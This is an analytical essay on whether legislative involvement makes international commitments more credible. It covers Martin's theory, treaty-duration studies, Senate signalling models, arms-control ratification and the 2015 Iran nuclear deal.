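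Martin studied food aid through detailed history rather than statistics. Accepting one shipment of surplus grain requires little trust, but a government that plans its own farming and budget around American grain needs to know that the grain will still arrive in several years, and Congress controls the money. Looking at Egypt, India and other recipients, Martin found that attempts to use food aid in ways that required long-term commitments did not succeed without congressional support. This fits her theory well, since Congress was needed for the promises that extended furthest into the future. It is less clear how much the procedure contributed, because Congress might have supported programmes that were popular anyway, and popular programmes tend to last.

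The European Union offers a more demanding test because its members make the same promise at the same time. Many European laws are directives, which set a goal and leave each country to write it into national law by a deadline. The deadlines can be long, so the parliament that has to pass the law may have changed hands since a minister agreed to the directive in Brussels. König (2007), in *Discontinuity*, asks how far today's governments can reliably commit future domestic majorities, which is a smaller version of Martin's problem.

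Martin compared how national parliaments oversee their ministers and how well their countries carry out EU directives. In Denmark, her main case, governments often lack a majority, so parliament has the motive and the means to watch them. Ministers seek a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate. She found that countries whose parliaments take part early and actively have much higher implementation rates than those whose parliaments do not.

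Denmark also has a capable civil service, which could explain some of its record. The usual measure captures only whether a country has passed the required law, and Danish practice in health care and environmental policy has looked less impressive than the country's official scores. An early parliamentary mandate might also improve the record by keeping Denmark from agreeing to directives that it would carry out badly. One could check this by looking at directives that Denmark opposed but other members adopted by majority vote. If Denmark still implemented these unusually well, its avoidance of difficult directives could not be the explanation.

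The statistical parts of the book call for some caution. Alm and Burkhart, who admire the book, complain that Martin relied on data collected by other researchers, explained her methods poorly and marked statistical significance inconsistently in the chapter on treaties and executive agreements. They consider the historical chapters the best part. Those chapters make the mechanism plausible, though a handful of well-chosen histories can't show how often it operates.

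### Milner and the cost of divided government

Helen Milner had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997). She argued that agreements between states create winners and losers at home, and that the branches of government often side with different ones. The further apart the preferences of the executive and the legislature, the less likely the state is to cooperate, and the more the terms of any agreement have to suit the legislature. One of her cases is the European Defence Community, a plan for a common European army. France proposed it and signed the treaty, but the French National Assembly blocked ratification in 1954.

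Martin and Milner make different comparisons, so their arguments can both be true. Milner asks what happens when the executive and the legislature disagree more. Martin holds the level of disagreement fixed and asks what happens when the legislature takes part through regular procedures. The invented numbers below are the percent chances that a state will keep a promise.

| | Legislature intervenes only occasionally | Legislature takes part by regular procedure |
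|---|---|---|
| Executive and legislature want similar things | 85 | 90 |
| Executive and legislature want different things | 40 | 65 |

In this example, disagreement makes promises less reliable, as Milner would expect, and regular participation makes them more reliable, as Martin would expect. If legislatures set up procedures only when they distrust the executive, as Martin believes, most real cases will be in the top left and bottom right cells. A researcher who simply compared states with and without regular procedures would then be comparing 65 with 85, and could wrongly conclude that the procedures do harm, even though they help in both rows.

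Milner and Martin can also both be right, because Milner is counting deals and Martin is asking about the quality of the deals that survive. In the earlier example, a partner spends 6 in the hope of gaining 10, so it needs a better than 60 percent chance that the state will keep the deal. Suppose the legislature approves 70 percent of proposed deals and the state keeps 80 percent of those. If the partner can wait for the vote before spending anything, its chance after approval is 80 percent and it should go ahead. If it has to spend the money before the vote, its chance is 70 percent of 80 percent, or 56 percent, and it should stay out. A legislature's approval is therefore most useful to partners who can wait for it.

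Some of the evidence on how often divided states make agreements counts against Milner. Ginsburg, in *International Delegation and State Disaggregation*, finds that federal states and states with two legislative chambers are more likely to sign treaties. He thinks dividing power at home and delegating it abroad mostly go together. This is only indirect evidence against her, because two chambers that agree with each other pose little obstacle to a treaty.

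Trade agreements suggest a compromise between the two views. In *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Elsig and Allee (2017) studied more than a dozen features of agreements concluded since the Second World War. They found that veto players, the people or bodies whose consent is needed to change policy, often go along with trade agreements but systematically influence what the agreements include and leave out. Researchers who recorded only whether a country signed would miss this influence, and might attribute an agreement's reliability to the legislature's approval when the agreement was simply easier to keep.

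### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a hard test for any theory of commitment. If one country raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs, but governments can't enforce a ban on torture by retaliating in kind, so pressure to comply has to come largely from inside the country.

Lupu (2015), in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements*, studied whether opposition groups in legislatures apply that pressure. A legislative opponent with a veto can block a repressive law, but a leader can also violate rights outside the law by having people beaten or abducted. Lupu argues that legislators make this riskier for the leader too, because ratification draws attention to violations and opposition politicians can use the information.

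Lupu estimated the effect of ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on freedom of speech, religious freedom, torture, political imprisonment and disappearances. For all five, ratification did more to reduce violations in states with more legislative veto players, and the improvement became statistically significant as the number of these players rose. This finding concerns the extra effect of ratifying, which is separate from the familiar observation that constrained governments behave better. Because well-behaved states may join treaties more readily, Lupu estimated each state's inclination to join from its wider treaty record, using a method from his earlier work.

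These results support Martin's first premise, that the power of legislatures matters after a state has joined. They are weaker evidence about regular procedures, because a parliament that played no part in approving the covenant could still contain an opposition strong enough to block a censorship law. In addition, Lupu's veto players are defending the promise, whereas in a trade dispute the most powerful legislators might want to break it.

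### Are democracies better at keeping promises?

Much of the wider research compares democracies with other kinds of state, so it tests Martin's claim only loosely. Democracies have powerful legislatures, but they also have elections, independent courts and a free press, any of which might affect whether they keep their international commitments.

The best-known argument is that voters can remove a leader who damages the country's reputation, which gives the leader a reason to keep promises. Voters might even want the leader to break a promise that has become burdensome, then want to replace that leader with someone foreigners will trust. But elections can also give leaders a reason to break promises. If the people who would lose from compliance are well organised and concentrated in marginal districts, a politician who wants to be re-elected will side with them.

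Findings on whether democracies keep their agreements differ by subject. Some studies find that democracies have a good record on trade and investment agreements, but others find them less likely than other states to comply with rulings under the GATT, the old world trade agreement. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Countries with a reputation for the rule of law at home complied more, but democracies complied less, because of popular pressure. Because the rule of law and popular government usually occur together, it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

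The sharpest disagreement is about military alliances. Alliances between democracies last longer, and several studies have found that democracies break them less often. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object that a durable alliance is not necessarily reliable, and argue that democracies are less likely to come to an ally's aid. Elections are one plausible reason. The majority that welcomed an alliance in peacetime may be gone when war comes, or may still support the alliance but oppose fighting that war.

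More recent work suggests that the democratic advantage comes from geography. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, point out that democracies cluster in regions that have become peaceful, above all Western Europe. An alliance there is rarely called upon, so its members have few chances to break it. Peace may also help to create democracies, because a state without a threatening neighbour can spend less on its army and spread power more widely. Once Nieman and Gibler account for how dangerous an alliance's surroundings are, democracies are only as reliable as other states. They cite France, whose democratic institutions did not stop it from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938.

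Gibler and Nieman's *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* used a split-population model, a statistical method that allows for the possibility that some alliances were never at real risk of violation. It again found no democratic advantage, and found that alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable.

This is strong evidence against a general belief that democracies keep their promises better, but weaker evidence against Martin's argument. Honoring an alliance requires a decision about war, often within days, which presidents and prime ministers can frequently make without waiting for a legislature. Her mechanism should work best for promises that need laws and budgets year after year. Refuting her would require showing that such promises are kept no more reliably when legislators have taken part from the start.

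### Promises that states meant to keep anyway

Selection is a problem for nearly all of this evidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 governments would keep their payments open with or without a treaty, and 40 would not. Fifty of the willing governments and 10 of the unwilling ones sign a treaty requiring open payments. If the treaty changes no government's behavior, 50 of the 60 signatories (83 percent) will still comply, compared with 10 of the 40 others (25 percent). Comparing those rates would make the treaty look very effective even though it had no effect.

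Simmons called this the most serious challenge to research on compliance but argued that Article VIII still changed what governments did. The IMF seldom punished violations, but accepting the article raised the expectations of traders and investors, who could take their business elsewhere. She found that the legal commitment had an especially strong effect in the first few years after a government lifted its restrictions, when it had a reputation to rebuild.

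Jana von Stein re-examined the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She used a statistical method meant to account for unobserved reasons for signing, such as a government's private determination to liberalise, and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a different method, comparing signatories with similar non-signatories, and still found an effect. Better statistical methods alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because comparing similar countries works only if the researcher has measured the differences that matter, including political will, which is difficult to measure, and von Stein's method depends on assumptions about factors nobody observed.

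Alliance treaties show why selection may be the biggest problem in the states that interest Martin. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) reasoned in *Careful Commitments* that leaders who expect to suffer for breaking a promise will be careful about what they promise. They found that, among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis, and defence pacts between democracies were more likely to limit the circumstances in which members had to fight. In the Southeast Asian defence treaty, for example, the United States limited its obligation to cases of "communist aggression" so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India.

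Keeping a modest promise does not show that a democracy would keep an ambitious one. But Chiba and colleagues do not conclude that constraint is an illusion. The leaders chose cautious wording because they expected the promise to bind them. Constraint is partly responsible for this careful selection, so a researcher who removes the effect of selection may also remove some of the effect of constraint. A full promise from a careful state should also be worth more to its partner. Martin came to put more weight on this kind of information. In *International institutions*, Martin (2017) describes such institutions as weak commitment devices that can also serve as costly signals, which are acts that a less committed government would not take.

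For a partner deciding whether to trust a promise, it may not matter whether legislative approval restrained the government or only filtered out doubtful promises, until circumstances change. A filter can only select governments that want to keep a promise when they make it, and the commitment problem is about what they will want later. The distinction also matters to anyone who proposes adding a parliamentary vote to an agreement. If the vote works only as a filter, it will identify the governments that already had enough support to keep their word but won't help the others gain that support.

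## Does choosing a Senate treaty signal a more serious promise?

American presidents can often choose between seeking Senate approval for an international agreement and taking an easier route. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) argued that presidents sometimes choose the Senate because it is harder. A president who means to keep a promise can show it by going through a slow and difficult approval process that a less serious president would avoid. The decision to seek the vote would be informative even if the Senate did nothing about the treaty afterwards. Martin's book argues instead that legislators make a promise more reliable by helping to carry it out.

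### Paying to be believed

A simple version of the model has two kinds of president. A committed president intends to comply for the long term, and an uncommitted one expects to break the promise when that becomes convenient. The foreign partner can't tell them apart, because both will say they are committed. Let k be the extra burden of the Senate route compared with an executive agreement, including the time it takes and the favours senators want in return for their votes.

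Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a committed president and 4 to an uncommitted one. The committed president values it more because the benefits of cooperation will last for years, while the uncommitted president will lose them once others discover the cheating.

| Cost of the Senate route (k) | Committed president, who gains 10 | Uncommitted president, who gains 4 | What the partner learns from the choice |
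|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pays and comes out 4 ahead | Refuses, because paying would mean losing 2 | Which kind of president this is |
| 2 | Pays and comes out 8 ahead | Pays and comes out 2 ahead | Nothing |
| 12 | Refuses, because paying would mean losing 2 | Refuses, because paying would mean losing 8 | Nothing |

The signal works only if k is between 4 and 10. At 6, the two kinds of president behave differently, which game theorists call a separating equilibrium. At 2 and at 12, they behave alike, which is called a pooling equilibrium, and the partner's beliefs don't change. Making approval too hard can therefore destroy the signal, just as making it too easy can.

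The model assumes that being believed is worth more to a committed president than to one who plans to cheat. That assumption fails in Cope and colleagues' example of an executive who goes through a difficult approval process in order to cheat. If a president wants a rival to dismantle its missiles and plans to break the promise the next day, being believed might be worth 15 to that president. The cheat would then go through any approval process that the committed president would, so no value of k could separate them. The model should fit a tax or trade agreement, whose benefits arrive gradually, better than an agreement that lets one side gain a large advantage at once.

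Martin predicts that high-benefit agreements will take the form of treaties. A committed president has no reason to accept a burden of 6 for a postal agreement worth 1, so a partner shouldn't read bad faith into the use of an executive agreement for minor business. A treaty may also reveal little when the stakes are very high. If the stakes triple, so that being believed is worth 30 to the committed president and 12 to the other, both will accept the burden of 6. A treaty on a very important subject is therefore informative only if such treaties are also harder to get through the Senate. They probably are, since opponents have more reason to fight them.

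Outsiders can't easily tell how much a president gave up to seek Senate approval for a treaty. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* argues that Senate approval uses up legislative time and political capital, and that the priority a treaty gets depends partly on what else the president and the senators could do with that time. A foreign ministry that sees a treaty go to the Senate may not know whether the president gave up a health bill to get it there or had little other legislation to pursue.

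Having a signal available can also leave presidents worse off. Suppose that only executive agreements exist and that partners trust every president halfway, which gives a committed president a net benefit of 5. If the Senate route then becomes available, with a political burden of 6, partners start to see an executive agreement as a sign that the president isn't committed. The committed president now has to go through the Senate to get the full benefit of 10, and ends up with 4 after subtracting the burden. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that this can happen when job applicants use education to signal their ability. So even if treaties do signal commitment, the United States isn't necessarily better off with two kinds of agreement than with one.

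### Do presidents use executive agreements to dodge the Senate?

A simpler explanation is that the president submits a treaty if enough senators will vote for it and otherwise calls the deal an executive agreement. Martin labelled this the evasion hypothesis. If it is right, the form of an agreement depends on the make-up of the Senate and is no evidence of the president's intentions. The political scientist Lawrence Margolis studied agreements from 1943 to 1977 and argued that the choice depended on how many seats the president's party held.

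The evasion hypothesis predicts that treaties will be more common when the president has strong support in the Senate, while the signalling model predicts this when the agreement is valuable. Martin tested both predictions on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999. She could not measure value directly, so she used three substitutes: whether the agreement had more than two parties, the size of the partner's economy and the partner's income per person. The value of the relationship, measured this way, predicted the use of treaties, but the distribution of Senate seats did not.

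This counts against the simplest form of the evasion hypothesis, though perhaps less than it seems. In this period the president's party usually held around half the Senate seats, far short of the two thirds a treaty needs. Presidents needed votes from the other party after almost any election, so the seat count may be a poor measure of how tempting it was to avoid the Senate.

The support for signalling is weaker. Martin's indirect measures of an agreement's value mostly describe the partner country rather than the agreement itself, so a routine agreement with Germany would count as more valuable than a peace settlement with a poor country. Senators may also insist on voting on important agreements, which would produce the same pattern even if presidents were not trying to signal anything.

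### How long the promises lasted

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko asked whether treaties last longer than executive agreements. Nyarko thought that researchers could not learn much about the two forms by guessing at presidents' motives. The study followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's list *Treaties in Force* and a companion guide that shows which agreements have dropped off the list since the previous year. Only 5 percent were Article II treaties. About 20 percent of all the agreements went out of force during the period, after an average of 7.3 years.

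He borrowed his method, survival analysis, from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment. Its main advantage is that it can include agreements that have not ended yet. An agreement from 2005 that was still on the list in 2012 had lasted at least seven years, and the method uses that information without assuming when the agreement will end.

Nyarko's model assumes that each agreement has some risk of ending in a given year and that being a treaty multiplies this risk by a constant, e^β, where β is the estimated coefficient for treaties. A coefficient of zero means that the form makes no difference, since e^0 is 1, and a negative coefficient means that treaties are less likely to end. Nyarko's coefficient was negative in every version of the analysis, including those that accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's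 support in the Senate.

Over the whole period, a typical treaty had about a 14 percent chance of ending, compared with 40 percent for a typical executive agreement. Nyarko's draft also gives figures of 0.15 and 0.5, which it calls probabilities but which appear to be cumulative hazards, meaning the risk added up over time. They correspond to probabilities of 14 percent (1 − e^−0.15) and 39 percent. The "typical" agreement in this calculation is a defence agreement with Mexico under Ronald Reagan. Presidents concluded only 1 percent of defence agreements as treaties, so the treaty estimate describes a very rare kind of agreement.

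The list does not identify the roughly 5 or 6 percent of executive agreements that presidents make on their own authority. Nyarko therefore made the assumption least favourable to his result, that these were the agreements that ended soonest. He removed up to a tenth of the executive agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, and treaties still lasted significantly longer than the remaining executive agreements.

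Longer survival fits the signalling model, but it also fits many other explanations. A sharper test is whether the gap between treaties and executive agreements grows when the Senate is hostile. Approval is then harder to win, so under the model only the most committed presidents should seek it. In the draft, Nyarko divided the agreements by a score that combines each party's seats with how reliably its members vote together. The coefficient was −1.315 when the president's support was weak and −1.171 when it was strong. This means a treaty was 27 percent as likely as an executive agreement to end in a given year when support was weak, and 31 percent as likely when it was strong.

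The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it is very small. If treaties lasted mainly because approval is hard to get, we would expect a larger difference when approval becomes harder. Nyarko called the result "merely preliminary", noting that approval was hard to get throughout the period and so varied little in difficulty. He left the comparison out of the published article. The comparison is weak evidence for signalling, and the much stronger finding that treaties last longer doesn't strengthen it.

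Nyarko also suggests that treaties could signal commitment even if they were no harder to make than executive agreements, and compares them to children's "pinky promises." Linking little fingers takes almost no effort, but a child who always keeps pinky promises and sometimes breaks ordinary ones gives the gesture a meaning, and then has a reason to protect it. Presidents might likewise keep up a habit of using treaties for promises they intend to last.

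If presidents hardly ever use treaties, partners have less reason to doubt the seriousness of a promise made in another form. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration, and *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes the Article II process as having declined for decades.

### Agreements that end on schedule

Nyarko's method counts every agreement that leaves the list as a failure. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements end because the parties wanted them to. She compares them to treatment for a broken leg, which hasn't failed if the patient stops coming to the hospital because the leg has healed.

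Her main example is American food aid, which Martin had used as evidence for the importance of Congress. The United States signed four agreements with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s to supply surplus farm goods. Each was an executive agreement under a law that Congress had already passed, and each covered a limited period. Cotton appeared in all four, but tobacco and tallow dropped out of some later ones, and the value of the exports varied. Both governments wanted to adjust the terms as harvests and prices changed, so a single permanent agreement would have suited them less.

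Suppose the United States signs five consecutive three-year agreements to supply wheat and delivers everything it promised. It has kept its word for fifteen years, but a dataset of how long agreements last would show five that ended after three years. A tax treaty left unchanged over the same period would show as still in force. If executive agreements include many more of these short-term arrangements than treaties do, treaties will seem more durable even if the United States keeps both kinds of promise equally well.

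Koremenos has some evidence that presidents use executive agreements and treaties for different kinds of deals. Her random sample of 234 agreements from around the world included 76 with the United States as a party. Among these, the executive agreements were much more likely than the treaties to deal with conditions that were hard to predict, such as commodity prices, and much more likely to have a fixed end date. The sample is small, but the differences were statistically significant. Nyarko did take subject matter into account, but that isn't enough if presidents use executive agreements for short-term business and treaties for permanent rules within a single subject, such as agriculture.

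An end date can even make a promise more credible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 limited exports to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted quotas that preserved their large market share, while African producers expected to grow and did not want to be held to small quotas. The countries probably could not have agreed on a permanent division, or the growing producers would have had a reason to cheat later. Because the agreement was temporary, every country could accept its quota for a few years and then bargain again. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one.

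The coffee agreement was an Article II treaty for the United States and has long been off the list, while the convention against racial discrimination is still on it. Koremenos thinks the coffee agreement was arguably the more serious commitment, because it required the United States to depart from its free-market principles, while many of the human rights treaties it has joined require little change in what it does.

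Nyarko answers that an end date may itself reflect doubts about reliability, since a government that distrusts its partner has a reason to keep the deal short. That must be true of some agreements, but Swaine replies in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that nobody knows how many, or which side had the doubts.

Swaine also points out that the list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States or the other party may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one, and only an American withdrawal reveals much about American reliability. The list can also overstate reliability, because an agreement may stay on it even after a state has violated it for years or everyone has forgotten it. Swaine calls some of these agreements "zombie pacts."

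One could improve the test by reading the texts and separating agreements that expired on schedule from those that one party left early. If the United States left executive agreements early more often than comparable treaties, that would be evidence of a difference in commitment. Nyarko's finding shows that the United States uses the two forms differently, which anyone who regards them as interchangeable has to explain. It is much weaker evidence on whether a partner who wants a particular promise kept should insist on a Senate vote.

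### Who insists on the Senate?

In the signalling model, a president chooses the Senate route to persuade a foreign government that the promise is serious. This can work only if that government knows about the choice before it commits. Swaine thinks such advance knowledge is unlikely in most cases, especially for agreements with many members, where dozens of governments settle a text without waiting to hear how the United States will approve it.

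The best evidence for the model would be foreign governments asking for a Senate vote. Martin wrote that American allies have sometimes asked the United States to turn old executive agreements into treaties as a sign of long-term commitment. Nyarko gives three examples of partners wanting the treaty form, and Swaine examines each one.

Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty followed an agreement that both houses of Congress had approved by ordinary majorities. According to Swaine, the Senate forced the change to a treaty. Soviet officials complained instead that the Americans wanted to put some of the commitments into a separate short-term protocol.

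In 2002, George W. Bush wanted to cut nuclear weapons through parallel pledges that would not be legally binding. Russia demanded a binding agreement and got one, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. A binding agreement did not have to go through the Senate as a treaty, but American senators demanded that this one do so.

The Philippines comes closest to fitting the model. Its government wanted a treaty on American military bases that both countries' senates would consider, but mainly because of its own law. The United States resisted sending the agreement to the American Senate, and the Philippine Senate's involvement ended the deal anyway. Swaine concludes that foreign governments rarely insist on the American Senate in particular.

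If senators usually drive the choice, the form of an agreement is poor evidence of what the president intends, though it might still be evidence about the agreement itself. Senators are likely to demand a vote on agreements with large and lasting consequences, and presidents may offer them one when they expect to win easily. Swaine suggests that this selection could explain why treaties last longer.

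Curtis Bradley, a law professor, also doubts the signalling explanation. In *Article II Treaties and Signaling Theory* (2019), he argues that domestic law and politics better explain why presidents still seek the Senate's consent, sometimes even for agreements they support and the Senate might reject.

Domestic law can also determine whether a president chooses a treaty or an executive agreement. Presidents concluded 94 percent of the extradition agreements in Nyarko's data as treaties, a far higher share than in any other subject. This is probably because American courts have never fully settled whether the government can hand a person over to another state under an executive agreement. In 1999 a federal appeals court allowed the United States to surrender Elizaphan Ntakirutimana to the international tribunal for Rwanda under such an agreement, but one judge dissented. Using a treaty avoids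 the risk that a court will block an extradition because it rests on an executive agreement.

Habit may explain some of the rest. Oona Hathaway, another law professor, argues that after the Second World War Congress gave presidents flexible authority to negotiate on trade, while human rights became so controversial that senators refused to give up their two-thirds rule. In her account, each subject kept its form after the original reasons had gone. Nyarko's figures fit this only loosely. Treaties made up 17 percent of human rights agreements, compared with 5 percent of all agreements, but most human rights agreements were still made in other ways. The treaty share in trade was close to the overall figure. Swaine replies that such totals count trivial agreements alongside famous ones, so the custom could still be strong for well-known human rights conventions.

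The signalling explanation has some support from inside the government. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, said treaties are used both out of courtesy towards Congress and because Senate approval sends a "powerful message" to the world. Both reasons could easily apply to the same treaty. A president might go to the Senate because senators demand it, then present the vote to other countries as a sign of commitment.

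### What a Senate debate can reveal

John Yoo, a law professor who served in the Bush administration, thinks the Senate provides a different kind of information. His leading example is a territorial dispute between the United States and China. Both countries would rather divide the territory than fight over it, but each has private information about its chances in a war and a reason to exaggerate them.

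Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The United States privately believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it expects 70 from a war after costs and will accept no less. China thinks the odds are even, so it expects 40 after costs and will offer the United States at most 60. They can't agree, even though both would gain from avoiding the war.

If China came to believe the American estimate, it would expect only 10 from fighting and would give up as much as 90. Both countries would then accept any division that gave the United States between 70 and 90. Yoo argues that the struggle for Senate approval helps bring this about, because it forces information about what the United States expects from the deal into public view. An administration that simply announced its chances of victory would be much less convincing.

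Senators normally debate a treaty after negotiators have agreed on its terms, which is a problem for this argument. The debate may come too late to save talks that failed because the two sides misjudged each other. Senators also have their own reasons to exaggerate, and administrations share much of the relevant intelligence with them in secret.

Yoo's argument is about whether states can reach a bargain. He does not claim that treaties are the most likely to last, and he agrees with Hathaway that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable. But a Senate debate can also help a partner who is worried about the future, because it shows which senators oppose the promise and why, and one of them may be president in ten years. The Senate approved Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia 95 to 0, which was good evidence that no large group of American politicians was waiting to get rid of it.

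### The ratification premium

So far the cost of approval has been a single number, k. In practice it consists mostly of things that particular senators want from the president, and some presidents have to give more than others. The political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz studied this in arms control. Most voters and many senators can't judge for themselves whether an arms treaty is safe, so they look at who supports it. A president known as a hawk, someone who favours military strength, reassures them because they expect him to reject a bad deal. A dove, who is keener on arms control, might sign a bad one out of enthusiasm.

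Doves can still get treaties approved, but they need endorsements from more hawkish politicians, who can ask for something in return. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz call this extra concession the ratification premium. It usually takes the form of more military effort in areas that the treaty does not cover. They adapt the old saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China. In their view, Hubert Humphrey, his Democratic opponent in 1968, could have gone too, but he would have had to concede more in return for support.

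They compare Nixon's SALT agreements with Carter's, and Bush's 2002 treaty with Barack Obama's New START. Carter approved the MX, a large new nuclear missile, in the same month that he signed SALT II, and he later promised higher defence spending. He never found out whether that was enough to win Senate approval, because he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

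New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Obama signed it in April 2010 and needed Republican votes to get it through the Senate. His administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. It raised its offer in November, largely to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whose lead many colleagues followed on nuclear questions. Obama also wrote to Senate leaders that he would go ahead with missile defences in Europe. On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour and Kyl against.

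The signalling model implies that Obama's concessions to senators should have made his promise more believable, because he gave up things he would probably have preferred to keep, while Bush gave up almost nothing for his treaty. But Russia strongly disliked the European missile defences, so Obama was reassuring senators partly with a policy that worried his treaty partner. A domestic favour, such as Carter's public works projects for the Panama Canal treaties, has no such effect abroad. Senators also couldn't be sure that Obama would keep his promises to them, and in 2013 his administration cancelled the last phase of the missile defence plan.

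New START's later history illustrates what a count of surviving treaties can miss. The treaty entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used one of its clauses to extend it for another five without a new Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on schedule in February 2026. A researcher who used only the start and end dates would record that the treaty lasted fifteen years and then ended, but would miss that the expiry was planned and that the suspension had done the real damage to the promise. The Senate's approval could not control Russia's behaviour.

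A president can also make large concessions to win support for a treaty and still lose the Senate vote. In 1996 Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions. To reassure doubters, he backed an expensive programme for maintaining American warheads without testing them. But the directors of the weapons laboratories, whose endorsement mattered most, gave the treaty only guarded support at the hearings. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Bower notes that observers considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

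The risk of defeat can deter even a committed president from seeking a treaty. If approval has only a 50 percent chance, and the president bears the burden of seeking it whether or not the treaty passes, the expected benefit of being believed falls from 10 to 5 for a committed president and from 4 to 2 for an uncommitted one. A burden of 6, which only the committed president would accept if approval were certain, now deters both. Some presidents who use executive agreements may therefore be fully committed but bad at winning 67 votes, or faced with an unfavorable Senate.

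The 1999 vote showed other governments that a ban on testing lacked the support it needed in Washington. That was useful to know, but it did not make the American promise any stronger. The treaty could not enter into force without the United States, but the country had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume for at least a quarter of a century after the vote. Other states got the American restraint they wanted during those years, but it depended on a policy that any new president could have reversed.

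## Executive agreements and non-binding deals made without a legislative vote

In July 2015 a congressman asked US Secretary of State John Kerry why the new nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty. Kerry answered that it had become physically impossible to get treaties through the Senate. He was exaggerating, since the Senate had approved New START less than five years earlier, but the Iran deal had no chance of winning 67 votes, so Barack Obama could make it only in another form.

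Presidents also have reasons to avoid a vote they might win. A treaty can wait in the Senate for years, which is too slow for a president who wants to end a war within days. Senate hearings expose the terms to critics. A president can also easily adjust or drop a non-binding deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States told a United Nations legal body in 2025 that such instruments offer flexibility with "minimal procedural or other requirements."

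That flexibility is a problem for the partner. In June 2026 a senior American official said the Islamabad Memorandum, a deal to end a war with Iran, "gives us a dial." According to Pakistan Today's *US releases Islamabad MoU text with Iran* (2026), the official meant that the United States could increase sanctions relief as Iran's behaviour improved. Iran had to assume that Washington could also reduce that relief.

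Whether the deal is a sole executive agreement or a non-binding instrument, the partner learns little about how many American politicians support it, and has to worry about the next election. With a non-binding instrument, the partner has no legal claim either. (Executive agreements have lasted less long than treaties on average, though many of them end on schedule.)

### The 2015 nuclear deal

Iran made the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed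 it.

In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that the next president could revoke a deal made without Congress "with the stroke of a pen." Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter propaganda and replied that revoking the deal would violate international law. The senators' warning proved more accurate, and it gave Iran the kind of information that a Senate debate can give about a treaty before Iran had agreed to the deal.

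Congress then gave itself a role through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of May 2015, which covered any nuclear agreement with Iran, whatever its form. The president had to send Congress the text and supporting documents within five days. During a review period, normally 30 days, the president could not relax sanctions set by statute. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval to keep those sanctions in place, but the president could veto it. The deal's opponents therefore had to find the votes to stop sanctions relief, whereas a treaty would have required its supporters to find the votes for approval.

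| Procedure | Support a deal needs among 100 senators | Result with 42 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 votes to approve it | Fails |
| Ordinary statute approving the deal | 51 votes, and in practice 60 to end debate | Fails |
| Review under the 2015 act | 41 to prevent a vote on disapproval, or 34 to uphold a veto | Goes ahead |

In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution disapproving the Iran nuclear deal, two fewer than needed, and 42 voted against. The deal went ahead with less Senate support than an ordinary bill requires. None of the 42 was a Republican, so Iran could see that the deal depended on one party.

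The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. Donald Trump did so twice in 2017 and refused in October. This gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast procedure, but it did not do so. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. He could restore the sanctions himself because Obama had only waived them. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

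Under the deal's schedule, the legislatures would act last. In October 2023, the American administration was to ask Congress to end the sanctions permanently, and Iran's government was to ask its parliament to ratify stricter inspections. By then, the United States had left the deal more than five years earlier.

A Senate vote might not have kept the United States in the Iran nuclear deal, because presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own. But a version that could win 67 votes in 2015 would have needed support from at least 21 Republicans, and a Republican candidate would have found it harder to campaign against. Iran would probably have refused that version.

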